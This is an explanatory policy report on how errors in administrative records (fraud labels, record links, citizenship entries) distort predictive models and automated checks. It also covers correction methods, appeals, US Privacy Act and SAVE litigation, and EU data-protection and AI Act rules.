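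Their method applies the corrected loss with separate error rates for each decision. It also gives extra weight to people who got a decision that was unusual for someone like them, so that the group who got each decision resembles the whole population. Using simulated data with five combinations of error rates, the researchers tested the method's predictions of what would happen without an intervention.

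| What the model accounted for | Accuracy with 60,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Neither label errors nor the decision's effect | 47% to 56% |
| The decision's effect only | 51% to 75% |
| The decision's effect ignored, but labels correct | 60% to 62% |
| Both, with estimated error rates | 65% to 69% |
| Both, with known error rates | 73% to 75% |
| Trained directly on the true outcome | 77% |

The model in the second row scored 75% when the error rates α and β were equal, which leaves a 50% threshold in the right place. It did much worse when the rates were unequal.

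Agencies rarely know their error rates, but the method can estimate them from cases whose true risk is certain. The model's lowest score equals α if some requests are definitely honest, and its highest score equals 1 − β if some are definitely fraudulent. But if α is 2%, β is 30%, and even the most suspicious requests have only an 85% chance of being fraudulent, the highest score will be about 60%, and developers will wrongly conclude that β is 40%.

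The same thing happened when the researchers added artificial label errors to data from a health insurance lottery in Oregon. Nobody was certain to have a chronic illness, and the highest risk was about 85%, so estimates that relied on the highest score were poor. The method did well when it used the known overall rate of illness and people with almost no risk. An agency could get the overall rate from a random audit. The method still assumes that the file contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which is unlikely if social workers act on what they hear by phone.

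### Correcting wrong links

Wrong links between records are easier to deal with, because a reviewer can often tell from two entries whether they belong to the same person. In active learning, the software selects the pairs whose labels would improve it the most, and a reviewer decides whether each pair matches.

Tahamont, Jelveh and colleagues (2023), in *No ground truth?*, tested this by linking 1,000 people to files of up to 200,000 Oregon court records. The courts' own identification numbers showed which links were right. The linking software quickly became more accurate as it learned from more checked pairs, then levelled off after about 200. By then it did better than a popular program that learns without checked pairs. On files of up to 50,000 records, it did about as well as a program with access to all the known answers.

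The software's settings mattered as much as the reviewers' checking. By default, the software chose its questions from only 1,500 pairs. With that setting, its total error rate on the largest file was at least 54%, even after 1,000 correct answers. Increasing the pool to 150,000 pairs greatly reduced the errors. The test assumed that reviewers never make mistakes.

Two hundred labelled pairs of records are enough to train the software to recognise that "Bob" may be "Robert", but they can't be used to estimate how often it is wrong, because it selects unusually informative pairs that aren't typical of the file. An agency that plans to stop someone's benefit because of a link still needs to check a random sample of its links to estimate how many are false.

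### Using AI to find errors

AI can also help staff correct entries before anyone relies on them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food-aid programme. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. The simulation used real cases that state auditors had drawn at random and reinvestigated, partly by interviewing recipients.

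It compared three ways to choose what staff check before a payment goes out: a statistical model that ranks cases by risk, a language model that reads the case file and flags specific discrepancies (such as a wage that differs from the payslip), and a combination of the two. Of the 26 states with an error rate of at least 6%, the combination brought all 26 below the limit, risk scores alone brought 25, and the language model's flags alone brought 19. At the median, risk scores alone took about seven times as much staff time as the combination.

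Chohlas-Wood assumed, without having an AI read any case files, that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that staff could check a flag in half the time of an ordinary check. Under other assumptions about which errors are visible, AI flags alone were enough in as few as 14 places or as many as 27, counting the District of Columbia. The combination remained cheaper than risk scores in most places under every assumption tested, but measuring its real cost would require a trial with actual files.

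Such a system would probably flag the mismatch if an employer typed £1,900 for Denise's pay and her payslip showed £900. It would not find a second job that a claimant had never mentioned, because nothing in the file would point to it. Wrong flags could also delay payments or lead staff to ask honest applicants for more documents.

Comparing an entry with a payslip is more reliable than comparing it with other entries. Common tools for finding wrong labels train a model on all the labels and then flag those to which the model assigns a low probability. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, explains that this works only if errors are rare. When errors are frequent and systematic, the model learns them and assigns the wrong labels a high probability. If officials often mistake a recent move for fraud, the model will rate Denise's false fraud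 label as more probable than a correct one on a claimant who has not moved recently.

Automatic repair has the same weakness. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) reports that its method reduced label errors by about a quarter on average in tests that included photographs. A rival tool that corrected labels based on similar examples raised the error rate from 40% to 48% in one test.

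### Disputed and constitutive entries

An auditor checking fraud findings may repeat the original errors. If the auditor misreads Denise's tenancy agreement as the first official did, the estimated α will be too low, and the corrected fraud rate among movers will still be too high.

*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studied an extreme case, the recovery of patients after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody can know whether the patient would have recovered. The researchers built models using different but equally defensible ways of filling in these unknown outcomes. The models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes, but their predictions for patients with unknown outcomes could differ drastically. Ordinary testing therefore gave no reason to prefer one model over another.

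One response is to look for cases where experts agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) used data from a child-abuse hotline, where a model trained on removals from home gave low scores to some cases that screeners treated as high-risk. Adding the screeners' inferred agreement to the labels made the model more precise on these cases. This is sensible if screeners recognise dangers that rarely lead to a removal, but it makes the labels worse if every official makes the same mistake about people who have just moved.

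Sometimes it is unclear whether a record contains an error. *Multiple system estimation using covariates having missing values and measurement error* (2020) fitted a two-group latent model to linked New Zealand records of ethnicity and interpreted the groups as Māori and non-Māori, with 82.7% of people in the non-Māori group. When a person's answers differ between sources, the model treats at least one of them as wrong, but the person may identify differently in different settings or have changed their mind.

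Developers can still calculate how much their conclusions depend on the disputed judgement. If nobody can narrow the movers' α to a range smaller than 1% to 7%, their true fraud rate could be anywhere from 9.8% to 2.4%. Movers could be twice as likely to commit fraud as settled claimants or half as likely, so developers have no basis in the records for ranking one group above the other. Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis when developers know little about the errors, and describe the true crime rate as "empirically inaccessible".

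A constitutive record, such as an entry in England's land register, creates the fact it records, so there is no hidden truth for a model to recover. If a model gives the previous owner of a flat a 90% chance of being the "true" owner, that figure is not an estimate of who legally owns the flat, though it could help the registry find sales that look forged.

Copies of property records are different because they can be compared with the originals. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) found non-random errors and gaps in property data sold by commercial brokers, and recommended checking such data against open county records. This check would correct a broker's mistake but not a forged deed in the county's files.

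### Changing the task

If the error rates are unknown, an agency can choose a target that its records measure well. The benefits department cannot be sure which old requests were fraudulent, but it can tell whether the address on a tenancy agreement matched the one on the claim. It could use a model or a simple rule to find mismatches and then call the claimant. Denise could have explained that she had just moved. The department would have to treat a mismatch only as a reason to ask, because a mismatch does not show dishonesty.

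Another option is to collect better data on outcomes, but this can burden the people concerned, as random child-protection investigations would. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that further surveillance of them could raise serious privacy and consent problems.

Agencies often propose sending doubtful cases to staff. This helps only if the software can identify those cases and the staff have better evidence than the software. A model that has learned officials' mistakes may be most confident where they were most consistently wrong, so it would not refer those cases. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compared child-welfare caseworkers' notes with their formal risk assessments and found them often inconsistent. Neither gave a full picture of the family, so a reviewer with only the file would also lack relevant information.

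An office with a small caseload may do better not to automate. Amsterdam tried its Smart Check model on about 1,600 applications. An office that receives that many in a year would have to investigate all of them to measure a 1% false-entry rate in a single group. Its staff would then have established the truth about every applicant that year, leaving no applications for the model to score.

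## Can people get a wrong record corrected before it is used against them?

Correcting a model does not help someone whose own entry is wrong. They have to find out about the entry, prove that it is wrong and persuade the agency that made it to change it. Every office that copied the entry then has to change its copy. If any of this takes too long, the decision is made before the entry is corrected.

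### Finding out

If Denise's employer overstates her pay, she will notice when her benefit drops. The "fraud" label on her old request for an advance is much harder to discover. She knows that an official refused the request, but she may not know that it was labelled fraud or that developers have trained a model on that label.

Outdated entries are easy to overlook because they do no harm until somebody uses them. Four Texans in the lawsuit over SAVE, the American citizenship check, had become citizens after getting their Social Security numbers. They told Judge Sooknanan that they had no reason to think an old entry would affect their lives. The government launched the new system in May 2025 and published the legally required notices more than five months later, in an official journal that few voters read.

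Most agencies rely on a letter to notify people. They take the address from files that may be as outdated as the disputed entry, so people with wrong records are probably less likely than others to receive it. Robodebt and MiDAS both had this problem. Even a letter that arrives may come too late. One of the four Texans lost her registration without knowing it.

### Who has to prove what

Agencies can reasonably ask people for evidence that only they have, but they also ask for proof of things the government already knows. Texas, for example, gave naturalised voters 30 days to prove their citizenship, which DHS already had on record. A replacement naturalisation certificate costs more than US$500 and usually takes months, so a citizen who has lost hers and has no passport could easily miss the deadline.

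Correction procedures generally work better for facts, such as Denise's pay, than for judgements, such as whether she tried to cheat. American courts have held that people can use the Privacy Act to correct factual errors in federal files but not to reopen an official's judgement. Someone who loses such a dispute can add a statement of disagreement, which the agency must include when it passes on the record. A caseworker might read the statement, but a model trained only on the label would not use it.

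### When silence counts as confirmation

Many agencies treat silence as agreement. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, 400 of them wrongly. It writes to all 1,000 and acts against everyone who does not prove the flag wrong.

| Share of the 400 who prove the error | Flags reversed | Error rate the agency sees | People wrongly penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 8% | 320 |
| 40% | 160 | 16% | 240 |
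| 80% | 320 | 32% | 80 |

Suppose w is the share of flags that are wrong, and r is the share of wrongly flagged people who prove it. The agency then sees a reversal rate of only r × w, so a confusing letter that discourages people from replying will make the flags look more accurate.

Response rates are often low. About 40% of people in the Robodebt trials responded, and families in Telangana applied for a recheck of about a quarter of the ration cards the state had cancelled. More complete figures exist for E-Verify, which American employers use to check new staff against Social Security and immigration records. The US Government Accountability Office found that 2.6% of about 8.2 million workers checked in the 2009 fiscal year got an initial mismatch. 0.3% of all workers contested the mismatch and proved that they could work legally. The other 2.3%, about 189,000 people, got a final rejection.

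Most of those rejections were probably right. Westat, a research company that evaluated E-Verify for the government, estimated that about 6% of final rejections went to people who were allowed to work. Combining the two studies suggests that, even though their jobs depended on it, nearly a third of legal workers with a mismatch did not get it corrected (roughly 11,000, compared with 25,000 who did).

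By contrast, when Michigan reviewed the fraud findings that its MiDAS computer system had made and nobody had appealed, it reversed 85% of them. An agency cannot tell from a lack of replies alone whether its programme is more like E-Verify or MiDAS. It would have to investigate a random sample of the people who did not reply.

### Changing the source and the copies

Winning a dispute with one office may leave the original entry unchanged. A Texan who shows her passport to the county can stay on the voter roll, but her Social Security entry may still list her as foreign, and the next check could flag her again. Similarly, Kenya's vetting committees cleared people whose names then stayed in the refugee database.

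Asking the source agency to correct the record does not always work either. The D.C. Circuit's 2026 order in the SAVE case, *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, describes a naturalised citizen in Virginia who tried and failed to update their citizenship entry at Social Security before the November 2025 elections. DHS also keeps a record of each SAVE check for ten years, and correcting the Social Security entry would not by itself change an old result based on it.

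A trained model is harder to correct than a copy of a record. It does not change until developers retrain it, and even then, one corrected label will make almost no difference. In the earlier example, officials recorded fraud in 875 of 10,000 requests from recent movers and 495 of 10,000 from settled claimants. Removing Denise's label would reduce the 875 to 874. If 40% of the honest people with a fraud label got that label removed, the totals would fall to 685 and 457. A retrained model would still rate movers 1.5 times as risky as settled claimants, although the true rates are equal.

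Appeals also correct only false accusations of fraud, because people whose fraud went undetected have no reason to appeal. Developers who relied on appeals to clean their labels would therefore lower α and leave β unchanged.

### The Privacy Act and the matching rules

The US Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep the records they use for decisions accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to the person concerned. Congress passed the act partly because agencies were collecting information with what a later court called "inaccuracies that the citizen would never know of". The duty is limited, however, and according to the case law that Sooknanan cites, an agency breaches it by failing to check an entry when a check was feasible, necessary and proper.

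Someone who finds an error can ask the agency to amend the record. The agency has ten working days to acknowledge the request and must then correct the entry promptly or explain its refusal. If it refuses, she can ask for an internal review and then go to court. To get damages, she must show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully and that she suffered an actual loss. This procedure works better for a person with one known error and plenty of time than for a voter with a 30-day deadline.

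A 1988 amendment, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, does more to prevent harm. It requires a written agreement before a federal agency shares records for a matching programme. Before an agency can stop or reduce someone's benefit because of a match, it normally has to do three things:

- verify the information independently
- send the person its findings and explain how to contest them
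- wait for the programme's response period to end, or 30 days if it has none

The Act also requires the agency, when it verifies income, to confirm the amount, whether the person actually had access to the money, and the period in which she had it. That last requirement would have stopped Sam's false debt in the Robodebt example, because his employer's yearly total did not show when he had earned the money.

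These rules require the agency to verify the match whether or not the person replies. An agency's data integrity board can waive verification for some information about benefits already paid, if it has high confidence in the data. The larger gap is that the Act's definition of a matching programme mainly covers federal benefits, debts arising from them, and federal staff and payroll records. The verification rule therefore probably does not protect voters, who can lose their registration because of a wrong match.

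### League of Women Voters v. DHS

The League of Women Voters, which registers people to vote, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued over the new SAVE in September 2025. They argued that the government had shared Social Security data unlawfully and had failed in its duty to keep accurate records. In November the judge refused to suspend the system because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. They later produced sworn statements from the four naturalised Texans. Two had stayed registered by proving their citizenship, and the other two had lost their registrations.

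On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan ruled for the League and set the new system aside. She found that it broke a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act. The Privacy Act allows an agency to share records without consent for a "routine use", but that use must be compatible with the reason the agency collected the records. She held that checking voters had nothing to do with why Social Security had collected citizenship data, which was to decide who could work and claim benefits. The agencies had also started the new use without first allowing 30 days for public comment.

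She did not decide the accuracy claims. In a footnote, she called it "evident" that the government had breached the accuracy duty, citing the government's internal warnings about the data. But the Privacy Act has separate remedies for inaccurate records, so it was less clear that she could set the system aside on that ground. She also did not decide a claim to enforce the 1988 matching rules.

The government switched off the new features, then restored them for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio after a Florida judge enforced an earlier settlement with those states. It also asked for the June ruling to be suspended during the appeal.

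The D.C. Circuit refused on 4 September by two votes to one. The government argued that the confidentiality rule covers only records obtained or kept under laws passed since October 1990, while Social Security numbers date from the 1930s. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented, finding this convincing. The majority objected that the government had raised the argument only after it lost, and that Social Security's files had changed under many later laws. It also saw no reason to put the risk of error on eligible voters rather than on states, which could still use the old SAVE during the appeal.

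The government then went to the Supreme Court, where its chief advocate, Sauer, argued in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* that SAVE harms no voter because it never definitively identifies anyone as a non-citizen. He said it only reports whether federal records confirm citizenship, and the states decide what to do next. This is hard to reconcile with Sooknanan's description of SAVE, in which one possible answer is "Lawful Permanent Resident", a status that no citizen has.

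The argument also failed at the Supreme Court, but the Court still granted the government's request for a stay on 25 September. In the unsigned opinion, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the majority accepted that having to prove one's citizenship again is an injury. A League member in Louisiana with an outdated Social Security entry would probably have had to do so, which was likely enough to let the League sue.

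However, the majority expected the League to lose because of section 1373, part of a 1996 immigration law. This section requires DHS to answer states' questions about a person's citizenship. It also bars officials and agencies from restricting the exchange of such information with DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority thought those words probably overrode the limits in the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act.

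The D.C. Circuit had read the duty to answer more narrowly. In the same 1996 law, Congress expressly allowed Social Security to match numbers for employment checks, the scheme that became E-Verify, and restricted how employers could use the results. If a general duty to answer questions already permitted such matching, Congress would have had little need to authorize it separately. This argument is good on the duty to answer but weaker against the "notwithstanding" clauses, on which the Supreme Court also relied. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied in her dissent that those clauses restrain officials and agencies but do not cancel other laws.

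The majority also thought the government would suffer irreparable harm if it could not use the system it considered best for answering states' queries. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) quotes Jackson's criticism that the majority left out "any consideration of the harms" of keeping SAVE running, such as states cancelling the registrations of recently naturalised citizens.

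The stay came 39 days before the midterm elections. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, though they can still investigate individuals. The administration and Republican state officials argue that the ban does not protect non-citizens who should never have been registered. That argument is circular when a person's citizenship is in dispute.

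According to the Supreme Court's list of filings, the stay lasts until the D.C. Circuit decides the appeal and the justices have dealt with any request to review its decision. The list showed no later entries as of 29 November 2026. None of the three courts has ruled on whether Social Security's citizenship entries are accurate enough for checking voters. Section 1373 may not settle that question, because a duty to keep accurate records does not obviously restrict sharing them.

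### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. An agency normally has a month to respond. If it corrects an entry, it must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A person who disputes an entry can also demand that the agency stop using it while the agency checks it, with exceptions for reasons such as important public interests. This protection is stronger than the Privacy Act's, but only for people who know about the entry.

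Agencies that obtain data about people from elsewhere often have to tell them. In *Bara*, a 2015 case under an earlier law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Romania for letting its tax authority send people's income data to a health insurance fund without telling them. The GDPR keeps the general duty but makes an exception when a law expressly provides for the transfer and protects people's interests.

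The Court addressed the burden of proof in *Deldits*, decided in March 2025. A transgender man from Iran had received asylum in Hungary because of his gender identity, but the asylum register listed him as female. Officials refused to change the entry because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery. The Court held that an authority must correct an inaccurate entry in a public register and cannot refuse because no national procedure exists. It can ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but it cannot require proof of surgery.

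The Court also confirmed that accuracy depends on what the data are for. It reasoned that if the register recorded gender to identify the refugee, the correct entry would appear to be the gender he lived as. This could help people whose entries are accurate for one purpose but misleading for another. Social Security has defended its citizenship data as accurate for its own programmes, but under the GDPR that would not necessarily make the data accurate enough for checking voters.

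The GDPR requires a legal basis and safeguards for decisions made solely by computer that have legal or similarly serious effects. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU Court of Justice treated a credit score as such a decision where lenders relied heavily on it. A benefits office that nearly always follows a fraud score might therefore fall under the same rule, even if an official signs the decision letter.

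The EU's AI Act regulates data before anyone builds a model from them. Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for their purpose. Developers must also examine where the data came from and what they assume the data measure. A developer who used refused advances as a label for fraud would have to address the assumption that a refusal indicates fraud.

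This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that assess eligibility for benefits. Public authorities' existing systems generally have until August 2030. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not cover Robodebt. Article 10 does not give Denise a right to have her label removed from the training data.

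### Checking before acting

Automated checks can generate disputes faster than staff can resolve them. Katsas notes in dissent that SAVE queries rose from about 25 million in the 2024 fiscal year to 200 million in 2025. Suppose an agency sends 20,000 letters a week, as happened under Robodebt, and 5% of recipients appeal. That makes 1,000 appeals a week. If staff can decide 600 of them, the other 400 join a queue. After a year, about 20,800 people are waiting, and a new appeal takes about 35 weeks.

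The agency could hire more staff, but that would help only the people who appeal. Checking each flag before acting also protects those who never got the letter or could not find the proof. Whether it is worth the cost depends on how often the flags are wrong. Let c be the cost of a check, D the cost of delaying action on a correct flag, and H the average harm from acting on a wrong one, including the cost of any later correction. If the check reliably finds the truth, it is worth doing when

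c + (1 − w)D < wH

Suppose checking a flag costs £20 and delaying a correct action costs £50. If 40% of flags are wrong, checking is worthwhile when a wrong action does more than £125 of harm. If only 2% are wrong, the threshold rises to £3,450. An agency with very accurate flags could reasonably act before checking in small matters that it can quickly reverse. But it would have to know what share of its flags are wrong, and it would probably underestimate that share if it relied on complaints alone.

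The check often takes little work because another part of government already has the answer. In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for thousands of families after travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. Some had returned by a route the records did not cover, or had never taken the trip. HMRC had skipped a comparison with its own payroll records, which would have shown that many of the parents were still working in Britain. After complaints, it brought back the comparison and agreed to contact parents before stopping payments. Texas could also have checked its own driving licence records first.

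Delay can also do harm. An agency that waits may pay people who are not entitled to the money and never get it back, and an ineligible voter may cast a ballot. Once staff have confirmed that someone has died, the agency has good reason to stop payments quickly. If the only evidence is a mismatch, it can usually keep paying, or leave the voter on the roll, for the few days or weeks that a check takes. A benefits office can repay money it wrongly withheld, and some land registries compensate owners for registry errors, but a citizen who was wrongly kept from voting cannot vote in that election later.
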